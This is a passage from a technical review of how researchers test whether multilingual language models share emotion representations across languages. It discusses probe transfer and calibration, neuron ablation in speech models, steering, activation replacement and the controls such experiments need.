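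Transfer accuracy depends on whether a probe ranks the other language's sentences correctly and whether it puts its threshold in the right place. A probe can do one without the other. In the constructed model with a shifted baseline, the probe's threshold was in the wrong place. Paganelli, Civelli and colleagues (2026) measured the two abilities separately in *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing*, using probes that predict whether a model is about to answer a maths problem correctly.

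They translated 3,000 English problems into nine other languages and had eight model configurations answer each version five times. The probes estimated the probability of success from the hidden state at the last token of the problem, before the model began its answer. They measured ranking with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. They measured calibration by sorting predictions into ten bands and averaging the gap between predicted and actual success rates.

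| Probe for Qwen3-4B, average over nine languages | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on English | 0.729 | 0.125 |
| Trained on the language of the test | 0.758 | 0.031 |

The English-trained probe ranked problems in other languages nearly as well as probes trained on those languages, but its calibration error was four times as large. Ranking did not always transfer this well. Across the eight configurations, AUROC fell by 1.6 to 8.7 percentage points.

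Differences in success rates help explain the poor calibration. Qwen3-4B solved 71.6% of the problems in English and 14.5% in Swahili, so probabilities fitted to English won't necessarily suit Swahili. Paganelli and colleagues also rescaled the English probe's scores with a formula fitted on examples from all the languages. This left the ranking unchanged and reduced the calibration error only from 0.125 to 0.099. The improvement may have been small partly because a single formula can't correct errors that differ between languages.

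An emotion study should likewise report both AUROC and accuracy at the original threshold. That threshold may not suit Spanish if the Spanish sample contains fewer angry texts or its annotators apply the label more strictly.

Shared formulas could also explain the ranking result. Paganelli and colleagues kept the mathematical notation unchanged in translation, so all ten versions of a problem contain the same formulas. A probe that had learned to associate long formulas with failure would transfer well even if the languages shared no representation of what the words mean. Testing the probe on problems written entirely in words would show how much the formulas contribute.

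### Layers and model size

Rahbar chose the middle layer in advance, but the best layer to probe depends on the property and the model. Zhang and Zhong found that information about emotion in English peaks before the final layer. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) found that probes for grammaticality generally do best in the middle layers.

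A probe may transfer better in some layers than in others mainly because those layers contain more usable information. Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026), in *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, found directions for negation in English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese by subtracting the average hidden states of matched sentences. They used these directions to add or remove negation as six models translated. Directions from other languages worked in much the same layers as a language's own direction. The study tested steering, but the same comparison makes sense for probes. Low transfer in a layer is evidence against sharing only if the second language's own probe works in that layer.

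The evidence on model size is mixed. Wang and colleagues trained their probes on 50,000 English sentences and on versions of those sentences with words inserted, deleted or shuffled. They then tested the probes on sentences in six other languages that people had judged for grammaticality or that researchers had built to contain errors. The table shows model size in billions of parameters and the probes' AUROC.

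| Language | Llama 1B | Llama 8B | Gemma 2B | Gemma 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Dutch | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Italian | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Russian | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Japanese | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Chinese | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.67 |

The larger model does better in 11 of the 12 comparisons. Wang and colleagues also found that probes trained on other languages transferred less well than probes trained on English. They suggest that English dominates the models' training data and therefore their representations.

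Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025), in *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*, conclude that larger models rely less on a shared space and more on separate ones for each language. They used the logit lens, which applies a model's output layer to hidden states from earlier layers to estimate which words the model would produce if it stopped there. When small Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models answered multiple-choice questions in languages other than English, their middle layers favoured the English versions of the answers. In the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, answers in the language of the question became more probable from layer 22 onwards.

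The two results may be compatible. The logit lens measures how close a hidden state is to English or Japanese output words, while a probe measures only one property. A larger model could keep Japanese text further from English overall and still represent grammatical errors along the same direction in both languages. Alternatively, larger models may represent errors more clearly in every language, which would improve the probes and therefore the transfer between languages. Deciding between these explanations requires measuring the AUROC of probes trained on Japanese in both the small and the large model.

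### The missing matrix for emotion

Searches of a large preprint archive found no study that trains emotion probes on a model's unmodified hidden states in several languages and tests each probe on all the other languages. Such a study may exist elsewhere, but its absence is surprising given how often papers describe emotion representations as shared.

Several studies come close to testing emotion probes across every pair of languages. *Exploring Multilingual Probing in Large Language Models* (2024) describes sentiment probes in 16 languages, built from one English dataset and its machine translations. It reports each probe's accuracy in its own language and the correlations between the probes' weights, but not each probe's accuracy in other languages. Radwan and colleagues tested pleasantness directions from Japanese, Arabic and Russian stories, but only on English reviews. Xue and colleagues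 tested every pairing of five languages, but the vectors they transferred represent the task of labelling emotions.

In *Using Emotion Embeddings to Transfer Knowledge Between Emotions, Languages, and Annotation Formats* (2022), researchers trained emotion classifiers on tweets with one language left out. The classifiers did worse on the omitted language but still picked up clear signals of emotion in it. However, the researchers trained the models themselves to recognise emotion, which could create a shared representation that wasn't there before.

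### How to run the test

To test whether a model has a shared readout for anger in ten languages, a team first needs angry and calm texts about the same situations in every language, preferably written by native speakers. Otherwise, differences between sources can be mistaken for differences between languages. *Multilingual Emotion Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026), a study of models that process speech, used one collection of recordings for each language. Whether actors had performed the emotions affected how similar two languages looked at least as much as how closely related the languages were. The paper therefore attributes its uneven transfer results to the collections rather than to language alone. Reichman and colleagues have the same problem because their German texts are plays and their Hindi texts are short stories.

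Andrenšek, Koloski and colleagues (2024) found in *Evaluating and explaining training strategies for zero-shot cross-lingual news sentiment analysis* that similarity between languages wasn't enough to predict how well sentiment classifiers for written news would transfer, and that similar content and structure could be just as important.

The team should then divide the texts by situation, so that no situation appears in both the training and test data, even in different languages. Paganelli and colleagues kept all ten versions of each maths problem together for this reason. If the probe were trained on an English story about a stolen bicycle and tested on the Spanish version, it could classify the story correctly from the plot alone.

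The team should train one probe per language, using the same number of texts for each, and test every probe on every language, including its own. The accuracy of a language's own probe is the ceiling for the other probes tested on that language. The team should use separate validation texts to choose one layer for all the comparisons, because picking the best layer for each pair after seeing the test results would inflate the transfer scores.

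Testing each language's probe on the other language can reveal that a probe relies on cues specific to its training texts. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports an example within one language. It trained one set of emotion probes on texts full of emotion words and another on clinical descriptions without such words. In all six models, the probes trained on clinical descriptions transferred better to the texts with emotion words than the probes trained on those texts did to the clinical descriptions.

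The team should report results both with and without the correction for shifted baselines, which subtracts each language's average hidden state. The uncorrected results show whether one fixed probe works in both languages. If the probe transfers only with the correction, it needs an adjustment for each language.

The team also needs to know how far surface cues alone would transfer. It could train a simple classifier on emoji, punctuation and shared words, then test it across languages in the same way as the probe. This check matters because, in *Cross-Cultural Transfer of Emoji Semantics and Sentiment in Financial Social Media* (2026), sentiment classifiers trained on English posts lost the least accuracy in other languages when given only the emoji and the most when given only the text. The team could report the results as *Type and Complexity Signals in Multilingual Question Representations*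 (2025) does, listing the probe's accuracy in each language beside the accuracy of classifiers based on word counts.

Two further controls come from research on grammar. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* counts a probe as successful only if it outperforms probes trained on shuffled labels by at least five percentage points on average. It also tests probes on the word just before a sentence becomes ungrammatical, where they should fail. An emotion study could read the hidden state just before a text first shows any sign of anger. If the probe can already separate angry texts from calm ones at that point, it has learned some difference other than anger.

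Shuffled controls can score surprisingly high. In a separate experiment, Rahbar trained a language model to arrange sentences in the same way as brain scans of people reading them. The model reached 0.34 on a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match. When Rahbar trained it on scans paired with the wrong sentences, it still reached 0.31 when compared with the correctly paired scans.

The team should resample whole languages as well as texts when it calculates uncertainty. A matrix of ten languages has 90 transfer results, but a claim about languages in general is still based on a sample of ten.

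### What each result would leave open

If transfer comes close to the ceilings in both directions and is clearly more accurate than surface cues alone, the languages share a readout for whatever separates the angry texts from the calm ones. That difference could be unpleasantness rather than anger, and a test on angry and fearful texts would help to settle which. A shared readout also doesn't show that the hidden states are identical or that the model uses the direction the probe reads.

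If each probe works well in its own language but fails on the other, the two languages may have separate codes, or the probes may not be using a code that the languages share. Let s again be +1 for joy and −1 for anger, and let e be random noise. Suppose English sentences have the hidden state (s + e, s, 0) and Spanish sentences have (s + e, 0, s). The first number is a shared but noisy code, and each language also has a perfect code of its own. The best English probe has weights (0, 1, 0), because the second number has no noise. It outputs 0 for every Spanish sentence, so its accuracy on Spanish is 50%.

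The difference between the average joyful and angry states in English is (2, 2, 0). Used as a probe on Spanish, it gives 2(s + e), which has the right sign unless the noise outweighs the emotion. So before concluding from a failed transfer test that the languages have nothing in common, the team should try a difference of averages as well as trained weights, and repeat the test in other layers.

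## Intervening on emotion representations across languages

An English anger probe may work perfectly on Spanish even if the model never uses the information the probe reads. To test whether the model uses it, researchers intervene by changing part of the hidden state while the model runs and measuring how its answers change. Two 2026 studies looked for emotion neurons (individual numbers computed at a given layer) in multilingual models, but only one intervened.

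### Emotion neurons in a text model

*Lost in Activations* (Singh, De Clercq and Lefever, 2026) examines a version of XLM-R, a multilingual text model, fine-tuned on English sentences to choose among six labels (neutral, joy, love, anger, fear and sadness). Its macro-F1 on Arabic, Dutch, Japanese and Slovene was between 0.35 and 0.44 out of 1.

They recorded the 768 neurons in the second-to-last layer and rescaled each neuron's activity to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 within each language. Then they averaged it over the sentences for each emotion. A neuron counted as "polyglot" for an emotion if this average was above 0.5 in all four languages, and as monolingual if it was high in only one. About 15% of the emotion-sensitive neurons were polyglot, 35% were monolingual and the rest were weakly active. Arabic had 111 monolingual neurons, Japanese 98 and Slovene 13. The paper gives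 no figure for Dutch.

Singh and colleagues suggest that Slovene has so few monolingual neurons because it resembles English and relies on shared representations. The definition of "monolingual" could also explain the low count. Activity in Slovene and Dutch correlates at 0.94, so a neuron that is highly active in Slovene will usually be highly active in Dutch too and can't count as monolingual. Arabic's correlations with Dutch and Slovene are lower, at 0.77 and 0.84. If the study had included a close relative of Arabic, such as Hebrew, the Arabic count might have fallen without any change to the model.

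The counts also don't show that the model relies on its polyglot neurons to label emotions. A neuron could be active for anger in all four languages and still have almost no influence on the model's label. Singh and colleagues suggest switching neurons off as a next step.

### Switching off neurons in speech models

*Multilingual Emotion Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models* reports such an experiment on four models that process speech. The models labeled each recording as anger, fear, happiness, sadness or neutral. The researchers searched for emotion neurons in eight languages (Amharic, Moroccan Arabic, Bengali, English, Italian, Mandarin, Polish and Urdu) and held out French, German, Persian and Russian for testing.

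In each of the eight languages, they scored each neuron by how much more often it was active for one emotion than for any other. They averaged each neuron's scores over the languages, subtracted a small penalty if the scores varied, and kept the top 0.5% of neurons. Then they set these neurons to zero or amplified them by half.

To separate effects on one emotion from general damage, the researchers compared two changes in accuracy. Suppose switching off the anger neurons lowers accuracy on angry recordings by 15 points, while switching off another emotion's neurons lowers it by 5 on average. The selective loss for anger is then 10 points. In the four held-out languages (French, German, Persian and Russian), switching off the combined neurons caused selective losses of 7.9 to 19.3 points, depending on the model, and amplifying them caused selective gains of 3.6 to 6.5 points. The researchers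 used no speech from these four languages to choose the neurons, so this is good evidence that the neurons play a similar causal role in several languages.

Some of the interventions failed. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, amplifying neurons chosen from Mandarin alone worked slightly better in the held-out languages than amplifying the combined set. Switching off neurons ranked by their weakest score in any language had a small effect in the wrong direction in Qwen. Increasing the penalty for variation between languages shrank the effects in all four models towards those of randomly chosen neurons, because the penalty favoured neurons with uniformly weak responses. A model therefore doesn't necessarily depend on a neuron that behaves alike in every language.

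Effects were also weak for fear, but MiniCPM-o-4.5 recognised fear in only 0.8% of fearful recordings before any neurons were switched off, so its accuracy could hardly fall. Neurons' activity was more consistent across languages for fear and neutral than for the other emotions. Overall, the researchers estimate that the languages shared 30% to 59% of the emotion-related variation in the top neurons' activity, depending on the model.

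The paper's detailed results also include a removal test between pairs of languages. The table gives the selective losses for English and Mandarin in percentage points.

| Model | English speech, English neurons off | English speech, Mandarin neurons off | Mandarin speech, Mandarin neurons off | Mandarin speech, English neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio-Flamingo-3 | 7.4 | 5.2 | 6.0 | 9.0 |
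| Kimi-Audio | 13.2 | 10.3 | 11.4 | 10.9 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 5.8 | 5.9 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 10.5 | 8.7 | 10.0 | 11.6 |

On English speech, switching off the Mandarin neurons did 70% to 102% as much selective damage as switching off the English ones. On Mandarin speech, switching off the English neurons did about as much selective damage as switching off the Mandarin ones, or more.

Yet the sets from different languages shared few neurons. The researchers divided the number of neurons in both sets by the number in at least one, and the result was mostly below 0.10 and never much above 0.15. They call this overlap minimal, but two random sets, each containing 0.5% of the neurons, would score only about 0.0025, so even 0.05 is about 20 times the score expected by chance. The losses in the table suggest that largely different sets of neurons can belong to one shared mechanism, just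 as two probes with different weights can read the same code, so counting common neurons would have understated how much the languages share.

Speech has acoustic cues that text lacks, such as loudness, pitch and speed. If angry speakers raise their voices in all 12 languages, neurons that respond to a loud voice could produce these results without any shared representation of what angry words mean. The study is therefore weak evidence about emotion in text. It also cites Singh and colleagues for the finding that emotion neurons from one language fail to generalise to others, but that work compared patterns of activity and never tested whether neurons chosen in one language worked in another.

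### Information that a model doesn't use

Duplication is the simplest way for information in a model to go unused. In the constructed model that stores emotion as two identical numbers, the next layer might read only the second. If so, a probe that reads the first number is always right, but setting that number to zero doesn't change the model's answers. A model may also represent something its current task doesn't require, such as the anger in a letter when the task is to count the words.

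Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, found that removing a decodable property, in this case the language of the text, can have very different effects at different layers. When Qwen 3.5-2B answered Chinese prompts, 89% of the characters in its output were Chinese. Srivastav found the direction that best separated Chinese from English hidden states at each layer, then deleted it at one layer at a time. Deleting it in the early or middle layers left the output at 89% Chinese, but deleting it in the last layer reduced this to 18%.

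If deleting an anger direction at a middle layer has no effect, the finding applies only to that direction at that layer and doesn't prove that the model ignores anger. The model may not use that direction there, or later layers may use other parts of the hidden state to rebuild the missing information.

### Removal, steering and replacement

Three kinds of intervention can test whether English and Spanish emotion representations play the same role. Let h be the hidden state of a Spanish sentence, g the hidden state of an English sentence, and v an English emotion direction. Let Ph and Pg be the emotion components of h and g, the parts that lie in the span of a chosen set of emotion directions.

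| Test | New hidden state | What an effect on the Spanish answers shows |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | h − Ph, using directions found in English | They depend on a component found in English |
| Steering | h + αv, where α sets the strength | An English direction can change them |
| Replacement | h − Ph + Pg, using directions from both languages | An English emotion component can substitute for a Spanish one |

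Replacement is a form of activation patching, in which researchers overwrite a model's activations on one prompt with its activations on another. *When Meanings Meet* (2026) uses this method with prompts that ask a model to translate single words. Overwriting the whole hidden state would also transfer the topic and the language, so an emotion study should replace only the emotion component. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) compares replacement with a method that keeps the sentence's own hidden state and adds the average difference between two languages' hidden states to it.

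The three tests can give different results. In the constructed model with separate codes, the hidden state is (s, 0) in language A and (0, s) in language B. Suppose the next layer adds the two numbers and outputs "joy" if the total is above zero and "anger" otherwise.

Removing the first number, which holds A's code, has no effect on B. But adding A's joy direction, (2, 0), to an angry B sentence turns (0, −1) into (2, −1). The total is now 1, so the model answers "joy". Replacing the sentence's emotion component with one from a joyful A sentence gives (1, 0), and the model again answers "joy". Steering and replacement both succeed, although the model never uses the first number for ordinary B sentences.

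Rahbar's agreement directions and the function vectors of Xue and colleagues come from steering experiments, which do not show whether a model normally uses the added directions when it processes the second language. Removing directions can answer this, but that method also has limits. In Riemenschneider and Frank's arithmetic models, deleting one language's region ruined accuracy in the other, even though the vectors for matching numbers were nearly at right angles.

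### Earlier tests on grammar and gender

In *Cross-neutralising*, Choenni and Shutova (2020) tried an early form of removal on multilingual BERT and XLM-R. They trained probes on sentences from seven languages to predict grammatical features of a language, such as whether a possessor comes before or after the noun, and tested them on seven related languages. They then subtracted the average Spanish hidden state from the hidden states of sentences in the other test languages. In multilingual BERT, accuracy on possessor order fell by 50 percentage points on average in languages with the same order as Spanish and barely changed in the others. They conclude that the models encode such features jointly across languages.

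The same result could come from separate codes. In the constructed model, a pooled probe with weights (1, 1) gives a joyful B sentence, (0, 1), a score of 1. Subtracting the average joyful A sentence, (1, 0), leaves (−1, 1), which scores 0, so the probe can no longer classify it. An angry B sentence goes from −1 to −2 and still gets the right label. B loses accuracy only on joy, the label of the subtracted A sentences, because the probe adds the two codes together. Choenni and Shutova's probes were small networks trained on several languages at once, so they may have behaved similarly.

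Limisiewicz and Mareček (2021), in *Examining Cross-lingual Contextual Embeddings with Orthogonal Structural Probes*, tested how much a probe has to adapt to each of nine languages. One task was to predict how far apart words are in a sentence's grammatical tree. With a separate probe for each language, predicted and actual distances had an average correlation of 0.828. The correlation was the same with one probe and a separate rotation for each language, and it fell only to 0.813 with a single probe and no rotations. This is evidence that the languages nearly share a readout, but the study didn't remove any information, so it doesn't show whether the model uses what the probe reads.

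In a later study, *Analyzing Gender Representation in Multilingual Models*, Gonen, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2022) found that gender probes transferred between languages but removing gender information did not. They trained linear probes on multilingual BERT to predict a person's gender from a short biography. On English biographies, the English probe scored 99.3%, the French probe 98.1% and the Spanish probe 97.3%.

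They then trained a probe, deleted the direction it used, trained another on what remained, and repeated this 100 times in each language. Deleting the 100 English directions reduced the accuracy of gender prediction in English to 53.7%, the same as always guessing the more common gender. Deleting the 100 Spanish directions from English hidden states reduced accuracy only to 98.1%.

Gonen and colleagues found that only the first few directions matched across languages. For English and French, the cosines were 0.78 for the first pair, 0.60 for the second and 0.45 for the third, while the average absolute cosine over all pairs of directions was 0.04. A probe can transfer with only one good shared direction, but removal fails if even a few useful directions are specific to one language. Anger might show the same pattern. A probe trained on Spanish could transfer almost perfectly to English, even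 if removing the anger directions found in Spanish left anger easy to decode in English.

Gonen and colleagues measured what a probe could still predict after removal and did not test the model's behaviour. A new probe can be trained on whatever directions remain, but the model's later layers stay fixed. Removing the shared directions might therefore change the model's answers a lot, even if a new probe still scored 98%. An emotion study should measure those answers directly.

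### A worked example of replacement

The numbers in this example are invented. A team takes calm Spanish sentences, replaces the emotion component of each hidden state, and counts how many more sentences the model labels angry. If the new component comes from an angry Spanish sentence, the share rises by 40 percentage points. It rises by 30 points with a component from an angry English sentence and by 5 points with a random component of the same size. The random component indicates how much of the change comes from disturbing the hidden state, so the team subtracts it from the other two figures:

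(30 − 5) / (40 − 5) = 25 / 35 ≈ 71%

The cross-language effect is 71% of the same-language effect. This supports substantial sharing, because an English anger component has most of the effect on the model's answers that a Spanish one has. If the model could use only Spanish components in Spanish text, we would expect a figure near zero.

The 71% doesn't mean that 71% of the representation is the same. An English component might have 71% of the effect on every sentence, or the full effect on most sentences and none on the rest. The missing 29% could come from a code specific to Spanish, or from English components that are too weak or badly estimated. The 71% is also subject to sampling error. If the true cross-language shift could be anywhere from 25 to 35 points and the other two figures were exact, the result could range from 57% to 86%.

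Even a result of 100% wouldn't show that the representations are identical. The constructed model that adds two numbers gets 100% because (1, 0) and (0, 1) lead to the same answer, even though the two codes are at right angles. Thresholds can also hide differences. If the model labels a sentence angry whenever some number is above 1, inserting 3 has the same effect as inserting 1.5.

A result of 100% also applies only to the behaviours the team tested. English and Spanish anger components could lead to the same label but affect the model's reply to a complaint differently. Success with anger doesn't guarantee success with other emotions either. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* makes the related point that transferring single vectors successfully doesn't show that a group of emotions keeps its geometry and effects.

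The team should also insert components from sentences expressing other emotions. *Whether, Not Which* inserted activations from texts expressing one emotion into texts expressing another, such as rage into grief. It counted all 17 attempts as successful and concluded that the activations carried a general emotional signal rather than a specific emotion. If components from fearful English sentences made the model label calm Spanish sentences angry nearly as often as components from angry English sentences did, the 71% would mostly reflect something unpleasant emotions share.

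### Unusual hidden states

A large intervention can produce a hidden state that ordinary text never would, so the response may reveal little about how the model normally works. For example, when Srivastav added the language direction in the last layer of Qwen 3.5-2B, the output became almost entirely Chinese but tended to collapse into repetition.

A common control is to add a random vector of the same length. At layer 18, adding the language direction to English prompts made 99.4% of the output Chinese, while adding random vectors made 2.7% Chinese, so the size of the change alone doesn't explain the effect. But random vectors are a weak control, for example in the experiment that removed emotion directions while models classified tweets.

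Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, instead compare directions at strengths that produce equal side effects. They measure these side effects by how much each direction changes a model's next-word predictions on neutral sentences. They caution that directions matched this way may still disrupt the task itself by different amounts.

Replacement helps here because the inserted component comes from a real sentence and so has a realistic size, but its combination with the rest of the hidden state may still be unusual. The team can test for this by inserting the component from one calm sentence into another, which shouldn't make the model label the second sentence angry. It can also check whether smaller interventions have effects in the same direction. These controls make it less likely that unusual states explain the result, but they can't rule it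 out.

### Promoting output words

In the last few layers, adding an anger vector may simply make words such as "anger" or "furious" more likely. An English vector could then make a model label Spanish sentences as angry without changing how it represents the emotion of the text.

Intervening in the middle layers makes this less likely, and so does asking for answers that contain no emotion words. In the study of speech models, the answer was a letter, and the researchers randomly matched letters with emotions for each recording, so a neuron that only promoted the letter B would not have made the models more accurate on angry speech. But random matching doesn't rule out a neuron that favours the option "anger" whatever the recording. A better test would measure behaviour that doesn't involve naming an emotion, as Sofroniew and colleagues did when they steered Claude Sonnet 4.5's choices between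 activities. For example, researchers could test whether English and Spanish anger components have the same effect on a model's choice between two replies to a customer.

### Different directions for probing and steering

The direction that best detects an emotion may not be the best one for changing the model's answers. Sadeghi and Becker tested this for truthfulness and sentiment in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They used the earlier formula for probe weights, in which a larger penalty λ moves the weights closer to the difference of averages.

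In all six combinations of model and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference of averages than the best direction for probing. The best probes had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, but for truthfulness, steering along nearly the same directions as these probes had only 21% to 64% of the effect of steering along the difference of averages, with equal side effects. For sentiment, steering along the best probe's direction had 99% to 111% of that effect. Since sentiment is closer to emotion than truthfulness is, the gap for anger may be small, but a team would have to measure it.

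Suppose a team adds the weights of an English anger probe to Spanish hidden states and sees no effect. The languages may not share a direction for anger, or those weights may be a poor steering direction even in English. Steering English text first would distinguish these explanations, and the size of the effect would give a useful upper limit on what to expect in Spanish. The team should also try steering in both languages with the difference between the average hidden states for angry and non-angry text.

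Sadeghi and Becker also transferred directions between models, using mappings fitted on neutral text. The transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance performance of the receiving model's own probes. The transferred differences of averages kept 44% to 93% of the steering effect, and in 11 of 12 comparisons this was a smaller share than the probes kept. The mappings may cause part of this loss, and two models could differ more than two languages within one model do. But if languages follow the same pattern, high transfer accuracy for an English anger probe would overstate how well English directions steer Spanish.
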